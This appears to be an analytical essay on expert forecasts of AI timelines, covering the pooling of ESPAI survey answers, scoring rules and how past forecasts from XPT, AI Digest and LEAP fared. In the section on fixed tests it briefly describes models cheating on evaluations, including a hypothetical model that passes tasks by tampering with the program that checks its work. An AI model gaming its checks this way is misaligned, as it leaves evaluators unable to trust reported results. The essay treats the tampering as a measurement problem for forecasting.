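Adamczewski gets his preferred curve by combining the answers about HLMI and FAOL, using his flexible distributions and taking the median. He compares it with the curve from the original method, which treated the two milestones separately, fitted gamma curves by minimizing squared error and took the mean.

| | 20% likely by | 50% likely by | 80% likely by |
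|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, original method | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, original method | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| HLMI and FAOL pooled, new method | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The move from 2047 to 2073 therefore combines three changes, but most of it comes from pooling. When Adamczewski applied his own fitting and the median to each milestone separately, the 50% years were very similar to the original ones. The table allows another rough check. Joining the published points for HLMI and FAOL with straight lines and averaging the two curves, as the original method would have done if it had pooled them, gives a 50% year of about 2080. Real curves bend, so the true figure is probably a few years earlier, which means the other two changes account for little of the move.

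The median affects the ends of the curve. FAOL answers are much later than HLMI answers, so adding them should have made the 80% date later than 2110, but it is 2103. The pooled curve takes 55 years to climb from 20% to 80%, compared with 79 years for HLMI alone under the original method and 792 for FAOL. The pooled curve combines two groups whose 50% dates are more than sixty years apart, but a reader could conclude from it that experts are fairly sure about the second half of this century.

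The year 2843 is an oddity of the original method. The mean can't reach 80% until the curves of enough of the most doubtful respondents have risen, and the height of those curves that far in the future depends largely on the gamma formula.

Because the FAOL curve is so flat, a tiny change in the data or the code can also move its 50% date by several years. The curve gains a percentage point about every two years between 2051 and 2110, and about every 24 years between 2110 and 2843. This sensitivity may be why the reanalysis gives 2110 for FAOL by the original method, while Grace and colleagues give 2116.

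AI Impacts' *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* recommends Adamczewski's report and the code behind it, which anyone may use. AI Impacts planned to analyse later surveys with the same code. Portfolio's account of the 2024 survey still gives separate dates for HLMI and FAOL.

### One date for two definitions

The first reason to pool the HLMI and FAOL forecasts is that people who cite them often report only one. Adamczewski looked at 20 articles that cited the 2023 survey and found seven that reported a date for HLMI or FAOL. Six gave only HLMI, one gave both and none gave only FAOL. Seven articles are a small sample, and some careful readers do report both dates, as Sarma and colleagues do in their summary. But if most people will remember only one number, publishing both dates has much the same effect as publishing only the earlier one, HLMI. It also lets a writer who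 prefers the later date report only that one.

He also argues that anyone who refuses to combine answers that depend on wording should object to the original analysis too. It already merged the answers of people asked for years with those of people asked for probabilities, even though one group expected HLMI to take twice as long as the other did.

This second argument is weaker than it looks because high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labor (FAOL) have different definitions. A respondent who thinks a job is more than the tasks in it can coherently give different dates for the two. Conflicting answers to the year and probability questions are incoherent, since both questions ask about the same probability curve for the same event. If respondents read "every task" narrowly, as the evidence suggests, the HLMI answers are forecasts of an easier milestone, and averaging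 them with FAOL answers gives a date that matches neither milestone.

Choosing the weights is also difficult. The survey has 1,714 usable answers about HLMI and 774 about FAOL, so pooling them would give HLMI 69% of the weight. Adamczewski resampled the FAOL answers so that the two questions counted equally. This is reasonable, because the numbers reflect only how many people the organisers assigned to each question. But equal weighting still depends on which questions they asked. If they had added a third version, about half of all occupations or about the job of AI researcher, equal weighting would have produced a different date.

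Pooling makes most sense for a reader who thinks both questions are meant to measure the same thing and has no idea which wording works better. A reader who prefers one wording should use the date from that question. Either way, the two separate dates belong next to the pooled one, because the gap between them is one of the survey's main findings and can't be seen from the single figure of 2073.

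### "Never" and split opinion

The fitting step can erase an answer of "never". For example, a respondent might give 20 years for 10%, 50 years for 50% and "never" for 90%, which the analyst records as 100,000,000 years. The best gamma curve by squared error passes almost exactly through the first two points and reaches 90% after about 101 years. It is at 100% long before year 100,000,000, but missing the third point adds only 0.01 to the squared error, the most that an overshoot there can add. The analysis therefore treats a person who thinks the milestone may well never arrive as nearly certain that it will arrive within a few centuries.

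Log loss fails in a different way. It would be practically infinite for a curve that had reached 100% by the third point, so the best-fitting curve has to keep rising for a hundred million years. A gamma curve can rise for that long only by staying almost flat, so it gives roughly 30% for both year 20 and year 50, where the respondent said 10% and 50%.

A curve that is allowed to level off avoids both problems:

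F(t) = (1 − s) × G(t),

where s is the chance that the milestone never arrives and G is an ordinary curve for the date if it does. The organisers have to ask for s separately. If this respondent's answer were 20%, G would be 12.5% in year 20 and 62.5% in year 50, and F would stop at 80%. For the 2023 survey the improvement would be small, since so few people answered "never". Grace and colleagues report that their results were insensitive to the number they substituted for it.

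Combining the answers can also hide "never" responses, and it may hide more of them. If 55 of 100 experts are certain that a milestone will arrive by 2050 and the other 45 are certain that it never will, the median curve reaches 100% by 2050 and doesn't reflect the 45 at all. The mean curve levels off at 55%, so a reader can at least see a problem with a headline like "experts expect it by 2050". A median date taken from either curve would not reveal the disagreement.

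Split opinion makes a single combined date unstable, even if nobody says "never". If 51 experts are sure of 2040 and 49 are sure of 2140, the median date is 2040. If two of the 51 switch to 2140, the median becomes 2140. The mean curve falls only from 51% to 49% between those years, but the date at which it reaches 50% also moves from 2040 to 2140.

The FAOL answers come close to this. In Adamczewski's plots of everyone's probabilities, a large majority were very low for 2040 and 2060, and a few were high. For 2080 and 2100 they formed two clusters, one near 0% and the other near 100%. For 2500, most people were almost certain that machines would be able to do every job, but a minority still gave low probabilities. So a combined forecast of around 50% for FAOL early next century comes from many researchers who are nearly sure it will have arrived by then and many who are nearly sure it won't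 have, rather than from a typical researcher who thinks the odds are even. HLMI answers were also lopsided but never formed two such clusters.

### Disagreement and uncertainty on the same chart

For any single year, the two sources of doubt can be separated exactly. If pᵢ is each expert's probability that the milestone arrives by that year and m is the mean of those probabilities, then

m(1 − m) = average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) + average of (pᵢ − m)².

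The left side is the total uncertainty in the combined forecast, measured as a variance. The first term on the right is the experts' own uncertainty and the second is their disagreement. In year 40 of the illustration, the three probabilities are 100%, 58% and 10%. The total is 0.246, of which 0.111 is the experts' own uncertainty and 0.135 (55%) is disagreement. If all three had said 56%, the mean would have been the same and the disagreement zero. More research on AI progress might reduce the first term, and having the experts compare their reasons might reduce the second.

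Charts of the ESPAI have shown disagreement among respondents only informally, through a few dozen individual curves drawn behind the combined one. Adamczewski replaced the confidence band in those charts with a band that covers the middle half of respondents' curves, from the 25th to the 75th percentile. He tried wider bands, but a band that held 95% of the individual curves covered nearly the whole chart.

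The slope of the central line shows how uncertain a typical expert is, and the height of the band shows how much the experts disagree. For 2048, a quarter of them gave a probability below 1% and another quarter gave one above 60%. For 2103, the middle half of the answers ranged from 25% to 100%. Adamczewski is very confident that showing this range is an improvement, more so than he is about any of his other changes.

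The same method works without fitting if everyone was asked about the same year, as LEAP's panellists were for the Millennium question. The median and middle half of their answers can be charted directly.

A band still can't show whether opinion is split. The shading could look the same whether the probabilities are spread evenly from 1% to 60% or bunched at those two values. A small histogram of everyone's answers for one or two years, such as 2050 and 2100, would show the difference.

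The band around a pooled curve also mixes differences in respondents' views about AI with differences in what they were asked. Some were asked about tasks and others about occupations, and some were asked for a year and others for a probability. Adamczewski concedes that this makes it debatable to call the whole band a range of opinion. Random assignment makes it possible to separate the two, because people who received the same question in the same form differ only in their views and in how they read it. Four separate bands, one for each combination of milestone and question form, would show how much respondents disagree when the wording is the same.

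## Judging whether a milestone was reached and scoring the forecasts

Before a forecast can be scored, someone has to decide whether the milestone has been reached. Organisers can leave that decision to a fixed test, a named judge, a vote of the panel or an administrator. The method they choose also affects the dates forecasters give, because forecasters have to predict the decision as well as the technology.

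### Four ways to settle a milestone

The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) used a fixed test for its question about "advanced AI". A single system must pass a two-hour Turing test against judges who try to expose it as a machine, answer questions well across many fields, solve interview-level programming problems and learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* within 100 hours of play. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) reproduces the test in full. Different people who run these tests should reach the same verdict, but the question can't be resolved unless someone runs them. One team of forecasters noted that it may never resolve if researchers switch to another game.

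Forecasters in the XPT also estimated the probability that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by a given year that AGI exists. A human judge can take account of abilities that no test covers, but forecasters then have to predict one man's opinion. One team listed "Nick Bostrom Convincing" among the possible obstacles. Bostrom was born in 1973, so a question that runs to 2100 also needs a rule for replacing him.

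| | Superforecasters | All experts | AI experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2030 | 1% | 3% | 9% |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2050 | 20.5% | 45.5% | 46% |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2100 | 74.8% | 85% | 87% |
| Median date for passing the four tests | 2060 | 2046 | 2046 |
| 90% interval for that date | 2035–2120 | 2029–2097 | 2029–2100 |

About 30 superforecasters answered each question, but only five AI experts answered the one about Bostrom's agreement and nine the one about the tests. The superforecasters expected the tests to be passed before Bostrom agreed. They gave the tests a 50% chance of being passed by 2060, while a straight line between their answers for 2050 and 2100 gives Bostrom's agreement a 31% chance by then. Four months of discussion brought the superforecasters' forecasts of Bostrom's agreement closer together, but the standard deviation of the five AI experts'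 forecasts tripled.

The same line reaches 42% in 2070. Yet when the organisers surveyed 78 superforecasters after the tournament, the median chance of AGI by 2070 was 13%. That survey defined AGI as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, or an equally profound transformation, which may be a stricter definition than Bostrom's. The organisers also offered no reward for accuracy, and some of the results were incoherent. For example, the median superforecaster gave a 3.8% chance that world output would exceed its previous record by more than 15% in some year by 2070, but only a 3% chance by 2100.

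LEAP will count AGI as reached once more than half of its panel votes that it exists. Voting reduces the effect of individual judges' quirks, but the result depends on who is still on the panel. LEAP is planned to run for three years, so someone would have to reassemble a panel to hold a vote in 2050. Its members might also interpret the same definition of AGI differently from people today.

Having an administrator rule on whether a milestone was reached is the most flexible method, and its outcome is the hardest to predict. AI Digest, which publishes a newsletter on AI, asked people to forecast whether OpenAI would raise its rating of the risk from AI persuasion during 2025. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its risk framework that April, and Epoch AI reports that the question ended without a result.

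Some forecasters grade their own predictions. Planned Obsolescence (2026), a blog on AI, made ten predictions in January 2026 and graded them in August. One gave AI a 20% chance of writing a paper that a top mathematics or theoretical computer science venue could publish. By August, AI agents had settled more than a dozen open questions with proofs or counterexamples, but several readers doubted that the agents could explain the results well enough to write the papers. The blogger decided that AI had beaten the prediction "in spirit". Two AI models helped with the grading and gave different answers on another prediction, that AI could organise a child's birthday party. One answer was that this had probably happened without anyone documenting it, and the other was that it probably hadn't happened.

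### A vote share reported as a probability

LEAP's first survey, in 2025, described three scenarios for AI in 2030, called slow, moderate and rapid progress. Respondents forecast what percentage of LEAP panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose each one as the best match for the general level of progress. On average, experts expected 23% to choose rapid and 28% to choose slow. FRI first reported these figures as the chances of rapid and slow progress.

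Bouchard (November 2025) objected in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* that an expected share of the vote isn't a probability. A forecast that a candidate will win 55% of the vote doesn't mean the candidate has a 55% chance of winning.

Suppose two panellists both write 23% for rapid progress. Ana expects a mixed picture in which 23% of the panel chooses rapid and most people choose moderate. Ben thinks there is a 23% chance that progress will be so fast that everyone chooses rapid, and he expects nobody to choose it otherwise. The chance that rapid wins the vote is therefore zero for Ana and 23% for Ben. If Ben had thought the question asked for the single most likely share, he would have written 0%. The forecast share equals the probability that rapid wins only if the panel is sure to be unanimous and every panellist reports an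 average, as Ben did.

Connacher Murphy, who co-wrote the LEAP report, at first defended calling the figures probabilities, though he agreed to add that they referred to the "best matching" scenario. By 2 December, after another critic, titotal, had raised the same objection, FRI had changed the report, which now states that the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will say that AI most closely matches the rapid scenario. LEAP's later AGI question avoids the problem by asking for the probability that more than half of the panel will agree.

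Bouchard first complained that even the slow scenario contains a lot of progress. In it, AI can handle about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and robots in some homes can make coffee and load a dishwasher. Murphy replied that "best matching" covers slower worlds too, and that some panellists thought AI had already reached the slow scenario. His reply explains how to classify a world with little progress, but people may still have given higher forecasts because the lowest option was so ambitious. FRI could test this by giving a random half of the panel a fourth scenario in which AI stagnates.

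### Fixed tests with more than one result

Tests can also cause disputes, and faulty questions are not the only reason. In June 2026, METR gave three values for the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how it counted attempts in which the model cheated. METR did not consider the figures robust.

Whether a milestone was reached can depend on how testers count cheating. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at a set of tasks. It succeeds honestly in 50, fails in 30, and passes the other 20 by tampering with the program that checks its work. Its success rate is 50% if testers count cheating as failure, 62.5% if they discard those 20 attempts, and 70% if they count them as successes. A milestone of 60% success has therefore been reached under the last two rules but not the first.

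On 3 September 2026, GPT-6 Astra received two scores on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive environments that people can solve. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, reported 62.7% with its standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test. Astra scored 99.9% with another harness, which uses OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context. The foundation uses the lower score to compare models, while OpenAI describes the benchmark as saturated. A question about when AI would pass 90% needed to specify in advance which harness counted.

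The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several models are statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on the institute's forecasting benchmark. This kind of result can occur because the two groups are equally good or because the test has too few questions to separate them. A milestone that requires AI to match people should therefore specify how large a difference the test must be able to rule out.

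### Scoring a probability

For a question such as "will AI do this by the end of 2030?", the usual measure is the Brier score,

(p − o)²,

where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25. If someone believes the true probability is q but reports p, the score they should expect is

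q(1 − q) + (p − q)².

They can't change the first term, and the second is smallest when p = q, so honesty is the best strategy.

AI Digest's survey had three usable questions about whether OpenAI would raise its risk ratings in 2025. The median forecaster gave 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. OpenAI raised all three. The Brier scores for these forecasts are 0.16, 0.12 and 0.49. Their average is 0.26, slightly worse than the score for answering 50% every time.

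The void question about persuasion could have changed that verdict. The median forecast was 40%, so a "no" would have lowered the average to 0.23 and a "yes" would have raised it to 0.28. Four questions are far too few to judge anyone's skill, but the example shows that voiding one can affect who appears skilled.

### Scoring a whole curve

A forecast of a date contains a probability for every year, so organisers can calculate a Brier score for each year and add them up. If T is the year of arrival,

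score = Σ (F(t) − oₜ)²,

where oₜ is 0 for years before T and 1 from T onwards. This is a yearly version of the continuous ranked probability score. Suppose that a milestone arrives in 2028 and three people had made these forecasts:

| By the end of | X | Y | Z | Has it arrived? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 10% | 0% | 20% | No |
| 2027 | 30% | 0% | 40% | No |
| 2028 | 60% | 0% | 60% | Yes |
| 2029 | 80% | 0% | 80% | Yes |
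| 2030 | 100% | 100% | 100% | Yes |
| Score | 0.30 | 2.00 | 0.40 | |

A forecaster who is certain of a single year gets a score equal to the number of years they miss by. Y was certain of 2030 and missed by two years, so Y's score is 2. X and Z had the same median, but X does better because X put less probability on the years before 2028.

A logarithmic score would instead use only the probability that each person gave to 2028, which was 30% for X, 20% for Z and zero for Y. The penalty is −ln of that probability, so Y's would be infinite even though Y's forecast was close.

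If a forecast allows for "never", organisers also have to choose a last year for scoring, such as 2100. Otherwise, if the forecast's curve levels off at 92% and the milestone does arrive, every later year adds 0.08² = 0.0064 to the summed score for ever.

### Milestones that haven't arrived

Waiting for every milestone to arrive would postpone most scores indefinitely. One alternative is to score only the years that have passed. At the end of 2027, the three forecasters' scores would have been 0.10, 0 and 0.20, with Y's the best. A year later, after the milestone had arrived, they would have been 0.26, 1.00 and 0.36. Interim scores favour people who expect late dates until the milestone arrives, so they are a poor guide to who will have the best final score.

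If a milestone has not yet been reached, researchers can score each forecaster on 1 − F(now), the probability they gave that it would not have arrived by now. Medical researchers use the same method for patients who are still alive at the end of a trial, keeping them in the analysis as people who have survived at least that long.

For its most distant questions, the XPT used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting the forecasts of another group. Organisers can pay the rewards immediately, which gives participants a reason to think carefully about 2100. But if both groups make the same mistake, the score rewards them for it.

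Leaving out the milestones that haven't arrived is the worst choice, because it makes even perfect forecasts look too late. Suppose 100 milestones are each equally likely to arrive at any time in the next 20 years, and the forecasters correctly give each one a median of 10 years.

| Years since the forecast | Milestones that have arrived | Their average wait | How early they seem, compared with the median |
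|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25 | 2.5 years | 7.5 years |
| 10 | 50 | 5 years | 5 years |
| 15 | 75 | 7.5 years | 2.5 years |
| 20 | 100 | 10 years | 0 |

After five years, 25 of the 100 milestones have arrived, which matches the 25% chance the experts gave each one. All 25 arrived before the median forecast date, by an average of 7.5 years, so a journalist who looked only at them would wrongly conclude that the experts had badly underestimated progress.

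### What happened to the ESPAI milestones

In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander (2023) graded the 32 narrow milestones in the 2016 and 2022 ESPAI surveys. By his count, the 2016 respondents' median dates were too early for six milestones and too late for six. The "too early" group includes tasks that AI still hadn't done after the forecast date. Only one result fell outside the respondents' 90% range. They had been 90% sure that AI would have beaten the best human Angry Birds players by then, and it hadn't.

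The grading involves a lot of judgement. Alexander's table for the 2016 survey gives arrival dates for transcribing accented speech and for turning a video into a 3D model, but his table for the 2022 survey lists both as not yet achieved. Without these two, the number of early arrivals would fall from six to four.

The selection effect is at its most extreme for the 2022 respondents, who appear to have done much worse. Every median in the 2022 table is 2024 or later, so any milestone that had arrived by June 2023 had to be earlier than its median date. Nine had arrived by then, eight of them before the date to which respondents had given a 10% chance.

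The eight very early arrivals are better evidence. If the forecasts had been well calibrated, only about three of the 32 milestones should ever have arrived before their 10% dates, and probably fewer within the first year. But the eight aren't independent, because ChatGPT, released about three months after the survey, achieved five of the nine milestones at once. Respondents had expected those five to take between four and ten years.

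Three of the others had happened before the survey began. In 2019, for example, the program Pluribus beat top poker players, and all three judges who ruled on the milestones agreed that it played well enough to win the World Series of Poker. The 2022 respondents forecast that achievement for 2027. They may not have known about Pluribus or may have wanted more proof than the judges did.

The respondents also predicted the order of the milestones poorly, with a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between the expected and actual order. Beating Angry Birds had the earliest date in 2022, and AI still hadn't done it when Alexander wrote.

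Alexander suspects that many people give a distance that sounds reasonable, such as six years, no matter when they are asked. If the milestone arrived in 2023, someone who said "six years" in 2016 would look prescient, and someone who said it in 2022 would look foolish. The typical milestone date moved three years later between 2016 and 2022, about half the shift that a fixed distance would produce.

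### The XPT's settled questions

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of the XPT's 172 questions that had answers by mid-2025. Four concerned AI scores or achievements. Three of these asked about scores on MATH (contest problems), MMLU (multiple-choice exams) and QuALITY (reading-comprehension questions). The fourth asked when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it did in July 2025.

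| Outcome | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups had expected slower progress. Superforecasters had expected the Olympiad win in 2035 and experts in 2030, according to 112.ua's *AI artificial intelligence will reach human level* (2025), a Ukrainian summary of a Vox article.

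The Olympiad question asked for a date, so it could be counted as settled only because AI had won. Without it, the averages are 12% for superforecasters and 30% for experts, so the conclusion still holds. The other three questions don't have this problem, because a benchmark has a best score on any given day whether progress has been fast or slow.

The superforecasters did worse than the experts on the Olympiad, but the size of the gap depends on the scoring rule. Superforecasters gave the outcome one chance in 43, and experts gave it about one in 12. The Brier scores look similar, at 0.95 for superforecasters and 0.84 for experts. The logarithmic penalties, 3.8 and 2.5, are further apart because the difference between them reflects the ratio of the two probabilities.

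In *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), Steinhardt reports that forecasters he had commissioned in 2021 also underestimated the first year's progress on MATH and MMLU, with results in "the far right tail" of their distributions. He then made his own forecasts. According to Sarma and colleagues, his forecasts and those of the Metaculus community were the best calibrated, while superforecasters on the commercial platform Hypermind underestimated progress the most.

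The XPT forecasters underestimated progress on AI benchmarks but overestimated it for two other technologies. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and it cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Correcting all their technology forecasts for the error on AI benchmarks would have made these forecasts worse.

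Across all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat two simple formulas, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, but there was only weak evidence that it beat the no-change formula and none that it beat the trend formula.

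AI questions on Metaculus seem to be harder than average. Alexander cites an analysis of 1,373 yes-or-no questions, 56 of them about AI, which compared the site's forecasts with a simple formula based on how often similar events had happened before. Metaculus did better than the formula, but its advantage on AI questions was about 70% of its overall advantage. The AI questions may just have been more difficult, so this doesn't prove that forecasters understand AI less well.

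### One year of benchmarks, revenue and public concern

AI Digest's survey about 2025 had 421 participants, mostly recruited through social media and its newsletter. Half of them expected HLMI by 2030, far earlier than ESPAI respondents do. To compare their errors on different measures, we can convert each error into time. For the last column below, we assume that revenue grew at a constant rate during 2025 and that the other measures changed linearly.

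| Measure | Starting point | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Outcome | When it reached the forecast level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | Less than a month early |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | Less than a month early |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 3 months early |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 5 months early |
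| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 9 months late, if the pace continued |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $6.4 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 5 months early |
| Americans who call computers or technology the top national problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | Nearly 8 years late, if the pace continued |

The benchmark forecasts were good, though some were too high and others too low. The outcomes used to score them are somewhat uncertain. Epoch AI first reported an OSWorld score of 66.3%, and a later correction raised the forecasters' error from about 6 percentage points to nearly 13. The RE-Bench result comes from Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven tasks, and newer models might have scored higher.

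The revenue and Cybench forecasts were each off by about five months. The revenue error seems much worse, at almost half the actual value compared with 20 percentage points on Cybench, because when something grows almost fivefold in a year, a small delay makes a large difference to its value on a given day.

Part of the revenue error came from the form, which gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion, based partly on August 2024 data. The true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Many participants extrapolated growth of two to three times a year, but tripling the correct figure would still have produced only $19.2 billion.

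The error on public concern was in the opposite direction. Some participants had expected job losses and safety worries to attract far more attention than they did. The timing error here is so large because the measure barely changed. Since the forecasters expected one effect of AI too late and another much too early, no single correction works for real-world forecasts.

Epoch AI suggests that people did worse on these questions because they had less good data to extrapolate from. Some were also confused about incentives, thinking that AI companies would avoid publishing high Cybench scores because evidence of hacking ability might bring scrutiny. On biological and chemical weapons, many argued correctly that models would struggle to devise truly new threats, but they overlooked that OpenAI could also raise the rating if a model gave meaningful help to someone with only basic training.

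### LEAP's early results

Few of LEAP's questions have been settled so far, but two of its benchmark forecasts look too low. The median expert predicted 75% on FrontierMath by 2030, but GPT-6 Astra has already solved nearly all of the hardest tier. The longest 80% time horizon was close to the median expert's end-of-2026 forecast with more than seven months of the year left.

The selection effect applies here too. A benchmark forecast for 2030 can be shown to be too low as early as 2026, if scores have already passed it, but it's too soon to show that one is too high. FRI will have a fairer sample when it can score all the questions with the same closing date, including those on which little happened.

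Panellists have begun to revise their views. In the spring of 2026, LEAP repeated a question from its first survey about AI's impact by 2040, using a ten-point scale of technological importance on which electricity is level 8 and agriculture is level 9. The Forecasting Research Institute matched 264 experts and superforecasters with their earlier answers. The average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters. Most people had moved by less than a point, so the surprises on benchmarks hadn't led to a large change in views about AI's effects.

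### From next year to distant decades

Scores on short-range forecasts can reveal habits that probably affect distant forecasts too, such as stating ranges that are too narrow or ignoring an obvious trend. They also support using a group's median instead of one person's answer. But they are a poor guide to which expert is right about 2050.

In the XPT, participants' accuracy on the settled questions had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risks. Those risks were catastrophes rather than milestone dates, but AI Digest's survey found a similar result for dates. Participants who expected HLMI by 2030 were about as accurate in their forecasts for 2025 as those who expected it later.

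People can expect the same benchmark scores and still disagree about how much benchmarks matter. Epoch AI contrasts Eli Lifland, whose median date for AGI was around 2031, with Ege Erdil, who has argued that it is several decades away. Erdil could expect the same scores as Lifland next year but consider them weaker evidence of AI's ability to do real jobs. If those scores came in, neither would have a reason to change his date.

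The milestones that organisers can settle quickly are also unusual. Planned Obsolescence points out that its tasks were chosen partly because they were easy to specify, which also makes them easier for AI. Consistent with this, by August 2026 AI had achieved a perfect score at that year's Mathematical Olympiad but was nowhere near able to organise a wedding for 100 guests. Someone who extrapolated from mathematics to all human work would probably expect HLMI too soon.

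Revisions provide another way to check distant forecasts before anyone knows the outcome. A forecaster who expects to give a higher probability next month should raise it today, so changes in a good forecast should be hard to predict. Metaculus' date for its easier general-AI milestone fell from 2055 to 2033 after the release of GPT-3, rose again by about 15 years and then dropped sharply in spring 2022. Alexander found little news to justify the rise. These swings suggest that forecasters overreacted at least once, but they don't show which date was closest.

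A near-term question helps to choose between forecasters only if they give it different probabilities. Suppose we initially find the XPT's AI experts and superforecasters equally credible. The experts gave a 9% chance that Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, and the superforecasters gave 1%. If he does, the odds become nine to one in favour of the experts. If he doesn't, the odds barely change, moving to 99 to 91 in favour of the superforecasters. Even the experts thought it far more likely that he wouldn't, so we will probably learn very little by 2030 about which group to trust on 2050.
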